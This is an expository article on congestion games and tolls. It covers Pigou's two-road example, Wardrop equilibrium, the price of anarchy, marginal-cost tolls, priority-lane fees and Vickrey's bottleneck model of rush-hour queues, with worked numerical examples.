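# Tolls in congestion games and the gap between equilibrium and optimal cost

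## Congestion games, selfish equilibria and social cost

A congestion game is a mathematical model of users who share resources that become slower or costlier as more people use them. Drivers on a road network are the standard example, but the model also describes computing jobs that compete for machines and data that compete for links. Each user picks the option that costs them least, given what the others have picked. The users' total cost can then be higher than under another arrangement that no user has a reason to bring about alone. Economists, transport engineers and computer scientists have studied how large this excess cost can get and how far tolls, or charges for using a resource, can reduce it.

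The economist Arthur Cecil Pigou gave the basic example in 1920, with two roads between the same two places. Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, introduced the general model and showed that every such game has at least one stable outcome in which no player randomises. Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, list energy markets, machine scheduling, wireless data networks and sensor allocation among the model's later applications.

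### Players, resources and latency functions

A congestion game has players numbered 1 to n and a set E of resources. Each player i has a list of possible strategies, each of which is a subset of E. On a road network, the resources are stretches of road and a strategy is a route, so drivers with different homes or workplaces have different lists. In the basic model, every player must choose a strategy, however congested the resources are.

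Each resource e has a latency function ℓₑ. If x players use the resource, each of them bears the delay ℓₑ(x). Latency functions are never negative and never fall as the load rises. Much of the theory concerns affine latency, ℓ(x) = ax + b with a, b ≥ 0, where b is the delay on an empty resource and a is the amount each player adds to the delay. The delay depends only on how many players use a resource, not on who they are, which distinguishes congestion games from games in general.

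Write s = (s₁, …, sₙ) for an outcome, in which player i has chosen strategy sᵢ, and xₑ for the load on resource e, the number of players whose strategy contains e. Player i then bears the cost

cᵢ(s) = Σ_{e∈sᵢ} ℓₑ(xₑ),

the sum of the delays along the route. The social cost is the total over all players, and there are two ways to write it:

SC(s) = Σᵢ cᵢ(s) = Σₑ xₑ · ℓₑ(xₑ).

The two sums are equal because resource e appears in the sum over users once for each of its xₑ users and contributes ℓₑ(xₑ) each time. The sum over users is the natural one for thinking about incentives. Most proofs use the sum over resources because it makes it possible to compare two outcomes one resource at a time. Both sums weight everyone's delay equally, and neither reflects how unevenly the delay is distributed. An outcome is optimal if no other outcome has a lower social cost.

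### Equilibrium, with few users and with many

An equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can lower their own cost by switching alone. The practical meaning of this condition depends on how much one player affects congestion.

In an atomic game there are finitely many players, and each adds measurably to congestion. A player who thinks of leaving route P for route Q has to reckon with their own arrival on Q. The outcome is an equilibrium if, for every player and every alternative Q,

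Σ_{e∈P} ℓₑ(xₑ) ≤ Σ_{e∈P∩Q} ℓₑ(xₑ) + Σ_{e∈Q∖P} ℓₑ(xₑ + 1).

Nothing changes on the roads that P and Q share. The load on each new road goes up by one, and the switching player experiences the higher delay.

A nonatomic game has a continuum of users, each too small to affect congestion alone. The load xₑ is an amount of traffic instead of a head count, and the "+ 1" disappears from the equilibrium condition. An outcome is an equilibrium if every route that carries traffic costs no more, at current loads, than any other route between the same two places. All the routes in use between those places therefore cost the same. Transport researchers call this a Wardrop equilibrium, after John Wardrop, who formulated it in the 1950s. The social cost is still the same sum over resources.

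*Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (Sakos, 2025) starts with n players and two roads, one with a delay equal to the fraction of players on it and the other with a constant delay of 1. A single player changes the delay on the first road by 1/n. This effect goes to zero as n grows, so the atomic game becomes nonatomic in the limit.

The two models differ in the properties of their equilibria. Every nonatomic game has an equilibrium, and if it has several, they all have the same social cost. For example, if two roads have the same constant delay, any split of the traffic between them is an equilibrium, and every user's delay is the same whatever the split. Roughgarden (2007) explains in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* that, in general, the loads may differ between equilibria but the delay on each road does not.

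Atomic games with players of equal size always have an equilibrium too. Rosenthal proved this using a potential function, a single quantity that falls whenever a player lowers their own cost by switching. But the equilibria of these games can differ in cost, and if players differ in size, there may be no equilibrium unless they randomise. *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) gives an example with four routes and two players, one sending one unit of traffic and the other two. If the heavy player takes route 1 or 2, the light player does best on route 4. The heavy player then does best on route 3, which makes route 1 best for the light player. That makes route 2 best for the heavy player, so the light player returns to route 4 and the cycle repeats.

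### Pigou's two roads

Suppose one unit of traffic, made up of a very large number of drivers, has to get from one town to another. A wide road takes 1 unit of time however many drivers use it. A narrow road takes x units of time when an amount x of traffic uses it, so its travel time rises from 0 when it is empty to 1 when everyone uses it.

The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, and it takes less time whenever anyone is on the wide one. So every driver takes the narrow road, each has a delay of 1, and the social cost is 1.

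Now let x be any amount of traffic on the narrow road, with the rest on the wide one. The social cost is

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1,

which is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Half the drivers still take 1, exactly as before, and the other half take 1/2. Nobody has lost anything by comparison with the equilibrium, and half the drivers have gained. Yet the even split is not an equilibrium, because every driver on the wide road could halve their travel time by moving over.

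This happens because drivers ignore the delay they cause others. Suppose a small amount of traffic moves from the wide road to the narrow one when the narrow road has load x. Each driver who moves saves 1 − x, but the move delays the drivers already on the narrow road by a total of x per unit of traffic moved. The social cost therefore changes at the rate x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1, so moving traffic lowers it until x = 1/2 and raises it after that. Drivers keep moving beyond x = 1/2 because they still save time. At a load of 3/4, a driver who moves saves 1/4 and delays the others by a total of 3/4. Economists call a cost that one person's choice imposes on other people an externality.

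No single driver can fix this or has a reason to try. When everyone is on the narrow road, a driver who switches to the wide one still has a travel time of 1, and the benefit goes entirely to the other drivers, each of whom gains too little to notice. If a tenth of the traffic switched together, the travel time would fall to 0.9 on the narrow road but stay at 1 on the wide one, so each driver who switched would do better to go back.

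### What a toll changes

A toll changes how users compare routes without changing the latency functions. With a toll τₑ on each resource e, a user chooses the route with the smallest sum of ℓₑ(xₑ) + τₑ over the route's resources, instead of the smallest delay. The toll may be fixed or vary with the load. Adding delay and toll assumes that time and money can be measured on a common scale, which is the same for all users in the simplest models.

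With a fixed toll τ between 0 and 1 on Pigou's narrow road, drivers move onto it only while x + τ is below 1, so the load settles at 1 − τ instead of 1. A toll of one half gives the even split. The drivers are still selfish, but the toll charges them for some of the harm they used to ignore.

Social cost usually excludes toll payments and counts only delays, Σₑ xₑ · ℓₑ(xₑ), even though tolls also affect users' choices. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005), in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, point out that this is appropriate only if the authority can return the revenue to the users, directly or indirectly, for instance as an equal lump sum to each. A lump sum does not affect route choice, because drivers receive it whichever road they take. If refunds are impractical, or if the "toll" is itself a delay and cannot be refunded, the quantity to minimise is Σₑ xₑ · (ℓₑ(xₑ) + τₑ), which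 can require quite different tolls.

In Pigou's example with a toll of τ on the narrow road, a driver on the wide road bears 1 in time at equilibrium, and a driver on the narrow road bears 1 − τ in time and τ in money, which also totals 1. Before any refund, every driver is therefore exactly as badly off as with no toll. The total delay falls by τ(1 − τ), which equals the toll revenue, so drivers benefit only if they get the revenue back.

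### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

Comparing games of different sizes requires a ratio rather than a difference. In 1999 the computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed dividing the social cost of the worst equilibrium by the optimal social cost. For Pigou's roads this gives 1 ÷ (3/4) = 4/3, so the social cost at equilibrium is a third higher than the optimum.

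The price of anarchy of a class of games is the largest value that this ratio takes over the class:

PoA = sup over games G of (cost of the worst equilibrium of G) / (optimal cost of G).

The class usually fixes the type of latency function and leaves everything else open, as with all nonatomic games with affine latency. A single example therefore gives only a lower bound on the price of anarchy. Pigou's two roads prove that it is at least 4/3 for affine latency, and showing that it is no more takes a separate argument covering every possible network. The resulting guarantee holds even for a planner who knows roughly how roads slow down but does not know the map or who is going where. With tolls the definition is the same, except that the equilibria are those of the tolled game, while the denominator is still the optimal total delay.

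The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. It is the relevant figure if somebody can steer the players to a good equilibrium, for example by publishing a recommended route for each, because no player then has a reason to deviate. In nonatomic games it equals the price of anarchy, because all equilibria have the same social cost.

In atomic games, the worst-case and best-case ratios of equilibrium cost to optimal cost can differ even with two drivers, as in an example from Feige (2024), *Selfish Rounting and Price of Anarchy*. One road always takes 2 and the other takes x, the number of drivers on it. If both drivers use the congestible road, each takes 2, and neither gains by switching to the other road, which also takes 2, so this is an equilibrium with social cost 4. If the drivers use different roads, one takes 1 and the other takes 2. The slower driver would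 still take 2 after switching, so this is also an equilibrium, and its social cost of 3 is optimal. This game alone has a worst-case ratio of 4/3 and a best-case ratio of 1.

Sakos analyses the same game for n drivers, with a constant delay of n on the uncongested road. There are again two kinds of equilibrium. Either all n drivers take the congestible road, at a cost of n², or all but one do, at a cost of n² − n + 1. For even n, the optimum splits the drivers equally and costs ¾n², so the worst equilibrium always costs 4/3 as much as the optimum. The best equilibrium approaches the same ratio as n grows and the game comes to resemble Pigou's. With ten drivers, the equilibria cost 100 and 91 and the optimum costs 75; with a hundred, the equilibria cost 10,000 and 9,901 and the optimum costs 7,500.

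In atomic games with affine latency, an equilibrium can cost more than 4/3 times the optimum, and the choice of equilibrium matters in larger games as well as tiny ones. Roughgarden describes four drivers on a triangle of two-way roads, with latencies of either x or 0. One equilibrium has the optimal cost of 4, and another costs 10, which is 2.5 times the optimum.

Both prices also depend on what counts as an equilibrium. Players might randomise, or follow signals that correlate their choices. The broadest of the standard notions is the coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over outcomes in which no player gains by committing to one fixed choice instead. A broader notion admits more outcomes, so its worst outcome is at least as bad. For the atomic games that Paccagnan and colleagues study, with or without tolls, the price of anarchy is the same for all of these notions.

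## From 1920: charging users for the delay they cause

On Pigou's narrow road, a toll of one half produces the best split of traffic. This equals the delay that each driver causes the others when half the traffic uses that road. A marginal-cost toll, or Pigouvian tax, charges each user for the extra delay that one more user imposes on the others. In nonatomic games it eliminates the gap between equilibrium and optimum, under conditions that took more than thirty years to work out.

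### A dispute about carts and trucks

Pigou describes the problem without formulas in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Carts travel from A to D by two roads and spread out until the "trouble" of driving is equal on both. Moving a few carts from one road to the other may greatly relieve those that stay while hardly slowing traffic on the other road, so a "rightly chosen" tax on the first road can improve on the drivers' own choices.

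According to *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013), Pigou was less interested in traffic than in his broader claim that any competitive industry with rising costs produces too much, even if no firm harms another. The economist Allyn Young had objected in 1913 that when an industry's growth pushes up the rent of land, money changes hands but no extra resources are used up. Pigou accepted this objection where costs rise because of higher prices, but not where they rise because of falling productivity, which he illustrated with the two roads.

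The economist Frank Knight attacked the illustration in *Some Fallacies in the Interpretation of Social Cost* (1924). He argued that if somebody owned the narrow road, no tax would be necessary, because the owner would earn the most by charging a rent that kept use at the socially best level.

The algebra is short. Let the wide road always take time c and the narrow road take ℓ(x) with x drivers on it, and let r be the total traffic. A driver can always take the wide road for free, so the owner of the narrow road can charge c − ℓ(x) and no more. The revenue is x(c − ℓ(x)), and the total delay is

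x · ℓ(x) + (r − x) · c = rc − x(c − ℓ(x)),

a constant minus the revenue. The toll that earns the most therefore also makes the total delay as small as possible. Setting the derivative of the revenue to zero gives c − ℓ(x) = xℓ′(x). The left side is the toll. On the right, ℓ′(x) is the rate at which an extra driver slows the road and x is the number of drivers slowed, so the product is the delay the extra driver causes. For Pigou's roads the revenue is x(1 − x), which peaks at x = 1/2 with a toll of 1/2.

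Pigou dropped the two-road example from the second edition of his book, and for some decades economists considered the question settled. But Knight's reply did not solve the practical problem, because most congested roads have no private owner. McDonald suggests that a 1952 textbook collection, which reprinted Knight's article, may have revived interest in it. In 1954 the transport economist A. A. Walters used the two-road example to argue for a special licence to drive in central London between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. London introduced a very similar charge in 2003.

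### From two roads to a network

With two roads, the equilibrium is easy to find by hand. On a network, drivers making different journeys share some roads but not others, and it is not obvious that an equilibrium exists or how to compute one.

In *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), Wardrop stated two criteria for how traffic might spread over a network. The first describes the equilibrium that now bears his name, and the second minimizes the average journey time. The transport literature calls these the user optimum and the system optimum.

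The economists Martin Beckmann and Bartlett McGuire and the mathematician Christopher Winsten had started on the same problem in Chicago in 1951. Their report for the RAND Corporation, *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten, 1955), came out as a book the following year. They found that the user optimum solves a single minimisation problem for the whole network, even though each user tries to minimise only the cost of their own journey. They also proposed "efficiency tolls", which charge each road user for "his contribution to the total cost of others".

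Beckmann and McGuire (1955), in *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network*, explained equilibrium in words. Suppose 600 vehicles an hour use a road and this flow allows a speed of 30 miles per hour. If 700 drivers an hour would find the road worth taking at that speed, traffic grows and the speed drops. The situation lasts only if exactly 600 would choose it. They made the nonatomic assumption, that each driver takes traffic conditions as given, and noted that large trucking firms and armies might not fit it.

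According to *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies* (Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney, 2004), the book received eight favourable reviews, but none recognised what the network formulation had achieved, and researchers took over a decade to pick it up. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten had offered no method for computing solutions because they thought the computers of the time were inadequate. Once better computers arrived, researchers could solve the minimisation problem with standard algorithms.

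### Why the toll works

Take a nonatomic game with a fixed amount of traffic between each pair of places and with latency functions that are differentiable and never fall. Beckmann's function is

Φ(x) = Σₑ ∫₀^{xₑ} ℓₑ(z) dz.

The potential function adds up the delays drivers would meet if they joined each road one after another and each suffered only the delay present when they joined. Drivers don't experience this total, but it falls whenever one of them switches to a faster route.

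**Minimising Φ gives an equilibrium.** Move a small amount of traffic from route P to route Q. On the roads that only Q uses, Φ rises at the rate ℓₑ(xₑ), and on the roads that only P uses, it falls at that rate. Shared roads do not change. So Φ changes at the rate

(delay on Q) − (delay on P),

which is what the moving driver loses or gains. If Φ is at its minimum, no such move can lower it, so no driver has a quicker route.

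**Every equilibrium minimises Φ.** Let x be the loads at an equilibrium and y the loads of any other way to route the same traffic. The slope of each integral in Φ is ℓₑ, which never falls, so Φ is convex: its graph lies above its tangents. Therefore

Φ(y) ≥ Φ(x) + Σₑ ℓₑ(xₑ)(yₑ − xₑ).

The sum on the right is the total travel time of y minus that of x, with every road's delay fixed at its value in x. At those delays, every driver in x is on a quickest route, so the total for y cannot be lower and the sum is at least zero. Hence Φ(y) ≥ Φ(x).

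**The toll turns Φ into the social cost.** The social cost is Σₑ xₑℓₑ(xₑ). The derivative of xℓ(x) is ℓ(x) + xℓ′(x), a driver's own delay plus the delay that driver causes, and so

xℓ(x) = ∫₀ˣ [ℓ(z) + zℓ′(z)] dz.

The social cost is thus Beckmann's function for a different game, in which each road has cost ℓ(x) + xℓ′(x). A toll of xℓ′(x) on every road turns the original game into this one. If xℓ(x) is convex on every road, both earlier steps apply to the game with tolls, and its equilibria are exactly the optima of the original game.

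Φ is convex because latency never falls as load increases. The convexity of xℓ(x) is an additional assumption, which holds for every convex latency function, including affine latency, where xℓ(x) = ax² + bx. Without it, the first step still shows that each optimum is an equilibrium of the tolled game, but the second step fails and there may be other, worse equilibria. With finitely many players, there can be worse equilibria even for affine latency.

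In Pigou's example, where x is the load on the narrow road, the potential Φ(x) = x²/2 + (1 − x) is smallest at the equilibrium, x = 1, while the social cost x² + (1 − x) is smallest at x = 1/2. A toll equal to the load raises the narrow road's cost from x to 2x, which equals the wide road's cost of 1 at x = 1/2. The toll therefore moves the equilibrium to x = 1/2 and reduces the total delay from 1 to 3/4.

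The two functions differ only in the factor of one half on x², and that factor does not always matter. If the two roads had delays of x and 2x, with no constant part, the extra delay xℓ′(x) would equal ℓ(x) on both. The toll would double the cost of each road and change nobody's choice, so the equilibrium would already be optimal, with twice as much traffic on the first road as on the second. In affine games, the inefficiency comes from combining constant delays, which cause no externality, with delays that grow with traffic, which do.

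### A toll that moves with traffic, or a fixed one

An authority that knows the optimal loads x* can instead charge a fixed toll of x*ℓ′(x*) on each road. Cole and colleagues point out that, for affine latency, drivers then face a cost of ax + b + ax* rather than 2ax + b. These costs are equal only at x = x*, but that is enough to make x* an equilibrium.

The fixed toll works even if xℓ(x) is not convex. Adding a constant to a nondecreasing latency function leaves it nondecreasing, so all equilibria of the tolled game have the same delay on each road. Their loads can differ only where latency is flat, and the toll there is zero, so every equilibrium is optimal. But to set the fixed toll, the authority has to know how many people want to travel and where, whereas the toll xℓ′(x) requires only the current load and the road's latency function.

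On Pigou's roads, both kinds of toll produce the best traffic split even when r units travel instead of one. The best load on the narrow road is then r or 1/2, whichever is smaller. When fewer than half a unit travel, the fixed toll charges drivers more than the delay they cause others, but they still prefer the narrow road.

It does make a difference once people can stay at home. Suppose one road has delay ℓ(x) = x. There is one unit of potential users, and the values they place on the trip are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. A user travels if the trip is worth more than its delay plus the toll. If x users travel, they are the ones who value the trip above 1 − x.

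- Without a toll, the last traveller's valuation, 1 − x, equals the delay x, so half of the users travel. Their trips are worth 3/8 in total and their delays come to 1/4, which leaves a welfare of 1/8.
- With a toll of x, the condition is 1 − x = 2x and a third travel. The trips are worth 5/18 and the delays come to 1/9, so welfare is 1/6.

The toll raises welfare by a third because it keeps people at home whose trips were worth something to them, but less than the delay they caused. Welfare here counts the toll revenue of 1/9 as still belonging to the users. If it were not refunded, they would be left with 1/18, less than half of what they have without a toll. Even with an equal refund, those who still travel each lose 1/18 compared with the free road, while those who always stayed at home gain 1/9.

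If the number of potential users changes to r and valuations stay uniform, a toll equal to the load adjusts automatically, but a toll fixed at 1/3 is optimal only when r = 1.

| Potential users | Welfare, no toll | Welfare, toll equal to load | Welfare, toll fixed at 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.111 | 0.125 | 0.123 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.200 | 0.198 |
| 8 | 0.049 | 0.235 | 0.219 |

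The fixed toll loses surprisingly little, even when demand is eight times what the authority planned for. The free road does worse as demand grows, because it fills with trips that are barely worth making.

This example also shows the limit of Knight's argument. With no free road next to it, an owner of this road would maximise revenue, x(1 − 2x), by charging 1/2, and only a quarter of the users would travel. Welfare would be 5/32, or about 0.156, which is better than the 0.125 without a toll but below the optimum. The owner's interest coincides with everyone else's on Pigou's roads only because the wide road limits what drivers will pay.

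Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten already allowed for demand that falls as cost rises. They also saw that tolling every congested road was impractical, and concluded that if only some roads have tolls, the tolls should be higher on roads fed by free congested roads and lower on roads that compete with free ones. In McDonald's later numerical examples, the best toll on a road with a free competitor was roughly 25% to 45% of the best toll when both roads had tolls, because some drivers who avoid the toll congest the free road.

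The theorem also holds for much richer preferences. Su, Mehr and Sastry (2026), in *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations*, let each user value several destinations differently and add hard limits on capacity. A single cutoff separates those who travel from those who do not when there is one destination, but several destinations require a vector of thresholds. If a user's utility is the valuation minus the delay, and xℓ(x) is convex, finding the welfare optimum is again a convex problem. Marginal-cost prices, with a further price wherever a capacity limit binds, make that optimum an equilibrium.

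### Paying to go first

Tolls are compulsory, which is one reason voters dislike them. In *Selfish routing games with priority lanes*, Li, Skopalik and Uetz (2026) asked whether a voluntary fee could serve the same purpose. Every road in their model offers free regular service and paid priority service, and priority users go ahead of all regular users.

In this model, latency is linear and the users of a road pass through one after another. The user in position z has a delay of az + b, so the average delay at load x is ax/2 + b. If v users pay a priority fee ω, each has an expected total cost of av/2 + b + ω. A regular user waits for all v priority users and then, on average, for half of the other regular users.

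The fee equals the marginal cost at the optimal load x*, which is ax*/2. If all x* users on the road pay, each has a delay of ax*/2 + b and pays ax*/2 in fees. A user who refused to pay would go last and have a delay of ax* + b, which is the same total. Paying is therefore no worse than refusing, and every user bears the road's full marginal social cost, as they would with a toll. Li and colleagues proved that with these fees every equilibrium has the optimal total delay.

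On Pigou's narrow road, where the average delay is x, the priority fee is 1/2, and in equilibrium every driver on the road pays it. Since they all have priority, none of them gets ahead of the others. The fee is voluntary, but it raises exactly as much as the compulsory toll would.

A uniform fee on every road does not work in general. Li and colleagues construct a network in which a constant road with a delay of 1 competes with k + 1 other routes. Each of these routes has a total delay equal to its load, but route i, counting from 0, consists of 2ⁱ short stretches. The optimal fee is 1/2 per route, which means 1/2 on the single stretch of route 0, 1/4 on each of the two stretches of route 1, and so on. Any single fee is too low on routes with few stretches, where it deters hardly anyone, and too high on routes with many, where all drivers switch to the constant road and face the same delay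 as with no fee. A fee that adds up to t along a route, with t at most 1, saves t(1 − t) in delay, and t doubles from each route to the next. These savings total less than 1, while the optimum saves 1/4 on every route. As k grows, the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost approaches 4/3, the same as on Pigou's roads with no toll.

### When the right toll has a wrong equilibrium

Babaioff, Mundel and Nisan (2021), in *Beyond Pigouvian Taxes*, studied the case without convexity. Each person in their game either uses a public good, such as a road, or takes an alternative that is personally more costly, such as a bus stuck in the same traffic. When a fraction q uses the good, everyone suffers harm l(q), including those who do not use it. The total harm is therefore l(q), and the marginal-cost tax is l′(q).

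In one example from Babaioff and colleagues, l′ is 1 until 12% of people use the good and then drops to a small constant, say 0.1. The alternative costs 1.2 for the 6% of people who mind it most and 0.8 for everybody else. If only those 6% use the good, the tax is 1. Everybody else would rather bear 0.8 than pay 1, so this is an equilibrium. If everybody uses the good, the tax is 0.1 and nobody wants to leave, so this is an equilibrium too. The social cost is about 0.81 in the first case and 0.21 in the second. In simulations of 1,000 people who revised their choices one at a time, starting with 5% or 10% using the good led to the first equilibrium, and starting with 50% led to the second.

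The classical theorem excludes this by assuming that the total harm is convex. The tax then never falls as use grows, while the marginal person's cost of taking the alternative never rises, so the two curves cross only once, at the optimum. In an ordinary congestion game the total harm is xℓ(x), and assuming it is convex has the same effect. A road on which delay climbs steeply and then levels off, perhaps because traffic is already crawling, can violate this assumption.

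The damage this can do depends on the ratio H = M/m, where M and m are the largest and smallest values of l′. Babaioff and colleagues showed that the price of anarchy is H under the marginal-cost tax and √H under a constant tax of t = √(mM). If too many people use the good, each excess user causes harm of at most M to avoid an alternative that costs them at least t, so the loss is at most a factor of M/t. If too few use it, each person kept away bears a cost of at most t to prevent harm of at least m, so the loss is at most a factor of t/m. Both factors equal √H when t = √(mM). With H = 100, the bound falls from 100 to 10.

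They also proved that if the planner does not know the demand, no tax rule guarantees better than √H for every such ℓ, even if the tax varies with the load. A planner who knew the demand could set a tax that leads to the optimum. If only the road's users suffer the delay, as when the alternative is a train, for any given bound there are latency functions for which no toll rule keeps the ratio below it. These functions are flat, rise abruptly, then go flat again, so xℓ(x) is not convex for them either.

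## From 1969: tolls that remove queues

In the models so far, a road's delay depends only on how many people use it, and users choose a road or stay at home. But commuters also choose when to leave. In *Congestion Theory and Transport Investment* (1969), the economist William Vickrey modelled that choice for a single road with a bottleneck, such as a bridge. In the simplest version of his model, the right toll halves the total cost of the rush hour, and every commuter gets to work at the same time as before.

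### The cost of a rush hour

N commuters must cross a bridge that carries at most s cars an hour. If cars arrive faster than that, they queue and cross in order of arrival. All the commuters work just beyond the bridge and want to get to work at the same time, t*. An hour of queueing costs each of them α, an hour of being early costs β and an hour of being late costs γ. The rest of the journey takes the same time whenever they leave, so the model omits it.

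Vickrey derived these costs from the value of an hour at home and at work. As Bar-Gera, Boyles and Ravner (2026) explain in *Departure Time Choice with Parametric Heterogeneity*, β is the value of an hour at home minus that of an hour at work before the workday starts, and γ is the value of an hour at work after the workday has started minus that of an hour at home. β must be smaller than α, because otherwise commuters would rather sit in the queue than arrive early, and there would be no equilibrium.

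The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) derives the equilibrium from the first and last commuters to cross. The first meets no queue because nobody is ahead. The last meets none either, because they can time their departure to reach the bridge just as the queue runs out. If the first is a hours early and the last is b hours late, their costs are βa and γb. Identical commuters must bear the same cost c in equilibrium, and the bridge needs N/s hours to carry everyone, so

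βa = γb = c and a + b = N/s.

Solving these gives a = γ/(β+γ) · N/s, b = β/(β+γ) · N/s and

c = βγ/(β+γ) · N/s.

Everyone who crosses in between is less early or less late than these two, and queues for long enough to make up the difference.

If 6,000 commuters each drive across a bridge that carries 3,000 cars an hour, they need two hours in all to cross. In this example, the costs per hour are α = 10, β = 5 and γ = 20. According to *The Bottleneck Model* (Small, 2015), researchers usually use these ratios between the costs, which come from estimates Small published in 1982. If work starts at 9:00, the first commuter arrives 1.6 hours early, at 7:24, and the last arrives 0.4 hours late, at 9:24. Each commuter bears a cost of 8, for a total of 48,000.

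| Reaches work | Cost of being early or late | Queueing cost | Leaves home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:24 | 8 | 0 | 7:24 |
| 8:12 | 4 | 4 | 7:48 |
| 9:00 | 0 | 8 | 8:12 |
| 9:12 | 4 | 4 | 8:48 |
| 9:24 | 8 | 0 | 9:24 |

Commuters who arrive early leave home at a rate of 6,000 an hour, twice what the bridge can carry. Arriving an hour later saves an early commuter 5, so the wait in the queue has to be half an hour longer to cancel the saving. Two commuters who arrive an hour apart therefore leave home half an hour apart, and the 3,000 who cross in that hour all leave within half an hour. By 8:12 the queue has 2,400 cars. After that, only 1,000 commuters leave per hour, so the queue shrinks.

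The queueing cost rises steadily from 0 to 8 and falls steadily back to 0, so it averages 4 per commuter. Queueing accounts for 24,000, half of the total. Small points out that measuring congestion by travel time alone misses the other half. The formula for c does not contain α, so if commuters minded queueing twice as much, the queue would be half as long and would cost them the same.

### A toll in place of the queue

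The bridge cannot carry 6,000 cars in less than two hours, so some people have to be early or late. The total cost of being early or late is lowest when the cars cross between 7:24 and 9:24, because crossing at any other time would cost a driver more than 8 in earliness or lateness. This cost of 24,000 is therefore unavoidable, but the 24,000 cost of queueing is waste, so the total cost at equilibrium is twice the optimal cost.

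A toll that is zero at 7:24, rises by 5 an hour to 8 at 9:00, and falls by 20 an hour to zero at 9:24 equals the old queueing cost at every moment. If commuters leave at a steady 3,000 an hour, there is no queue, and the toll plus the cost of arriving early or late comes to 8 for each of them. Nobody can do better by leaving at another time, so this is an equilibrium. The commuter who arrives at 9:00 now leaves at 9:00 instead of 8:12 and pays 8 for the extra 48 minutes at home.

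The toll raises 24,000, an average of 4 from each commuter. Until commuters get this money back, each is exactly as badly off as before, as on Pigou's two roads. An equal refund of 4 each would halve their cost. Vickrey (1993), in *Principles and Applications of Congestion Pricing*, suggested using the revenue to lower any toll that drivers already pay outside the peak. He also proposed letting drivers wait in a lay-by for as long as the old delay and receive a voucher for the old toll, so that nobody could be worse off.

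The average toll of 4 is the marginal-cost toll of the static theory. With the toll in place, the total cost of being early or late grows with the square of N, and one more commuter raises it by 8. The average commuter bears 4 of this, and the toll covers the other 4. The toll on the bridge saves 24,000 only because it varies with time. On a static road whose cost per user grows in proportion to N, a toll would save nothing if everybody had to use the road.

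### Simpler tolls and less punctual commuters

An authority may not be able to change a toll from minute to minute. *Economics of a Bottleneck* (Arnott, de Palma and Lindsey, 1985) compares the equilibria with no toll, a coarse toll and a smoothly varying one. The transport researcher Laih showed in 1994 that the best toll with m steps removes m/(m + 1) of the queueing, according to *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* (Jalota, Di and Elmachtoub, 2026). A single step would therefore cut the total in the example from 48,000 to 36,000. Vickrey disliked steps because drivers race to beat a rise in the toll and loiter to wait for a fall.

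A flat toll doesn't reduce the total cost if everybody has to drive, but it can if there is an alternative. Suppose commuters can take a train that costs them 8 in time and inconvenience. With a flat toll of 4, people switch to the train until crossing the bridge costs drivers only 4 in time, which happens when 3,000 still drive. The total cost is then 36,000 and the revenue 12,000. The smoothly varying toll keeps all 6,000 on the bridge, and the total cost and the revenue are both 24,000.

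Jalota and colleagues proved that the flat toll that raises the most money raises at least half as much as the best varying toll, so the revenue loss in this example is close to the worst possible. In many realistic cases the flat toll raises at least two-thirds as much. Under that toll, the total cost is at most twice the minimum as long as public transport is not much worse than driving. In their calculations for the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge and central New York, a flat toll raised 80–90% of the maximum revenue and cost users at most 8–25% more than the minimum.

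Vickrey did not assume that everybody wants to arrive at the same time, though that assumption makes the algebra easier. In his example, 7,200 commuters wanted to pass the bottleneck at times spread evenly between 8:00 and 9:00. Spreading out preferred times hardly changes the queue and makes the toll more valuable. If the 6,000 commuters had preferred times spread evenly over one hour, they would still queue for up to 48 minutes, at a cost of 24,000, because they would still accept the same amount of queueing to avoid an hour of earliness or lateness. But each would cross closer to their preferred time, so the cost of being early or late would fall to 12,000, and the equilibrium would cost three times the optimum. With preferred times spread over an hour and 48 minutes, it would cost eleven times the optimum, and Jalota and colleagues note that the ratio has no upper limit.

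Drivers who keep switching to faster routes in a static congestion game end up at an equilibrium, but it is unclear whether commuters in the bottleneck model would. Bar-Gera and colleagues let β and γ vary between commuters, so that each had a single best time to travel, and expected this to help them reach equilibrium. Instead they proved that if commuters keep their order and each moves towards a lower-cost time from one day to the next, they may never reach it, even if they start arbitrarily close. Real traffic is fairly steady from day to day, so either the model or these rules of adjustment must leave out something important.

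### Equilibrium on a whole network

A flow over time extends the bottleneck to a network. Each road has a capacity and a fixed travel time when clear. Traffic that enters faster than the capacity forms a queue, and a driver who finds q cars waiting on a road with capacity ν waits q/ν. In the most studied version, drivers set off at fixed times and choose only their route. The flow is an equilibrium if no driver could arrive sooner by another route.

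In the static model, a road has one load and one delay, but in a flow over time, the delay a driver meets on a road depends on when they arrive and on what other drivers did earlier and elsewhere. A driver delays only those who come later, and delays nobody on a road that is below capacity. Equilibria can fail to exist if the model includes priority at junctions. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* describes two streams of traffic that cross at two junctions, where each stream has priority at one of them. Whatever route one stream takes, the other's best response makes the first better off switching.

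Ronald Koch and Martin Skutella, who introduced these equilibria, showed that the number of users who have arrived by a given time can be smaller than the best possible number by an unlimited factor. But José Correa and colleagues proved, assuming a then unproven conjecture, that the time until the last user arrives is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the minimum.

In *Algorithms for flows over time with scheduling costs*, Frascaria and Olver (2019) extended tolls to networks with one origin and one destination, where identical users choose both a route and a departure time. In the flow that minimizes total cost, nobody queues, as on the tolled bridge. The toll on each road at each moment equals the marginal saving from extra capacity on that road at that moment. These tolls make this flow an equilibrium.

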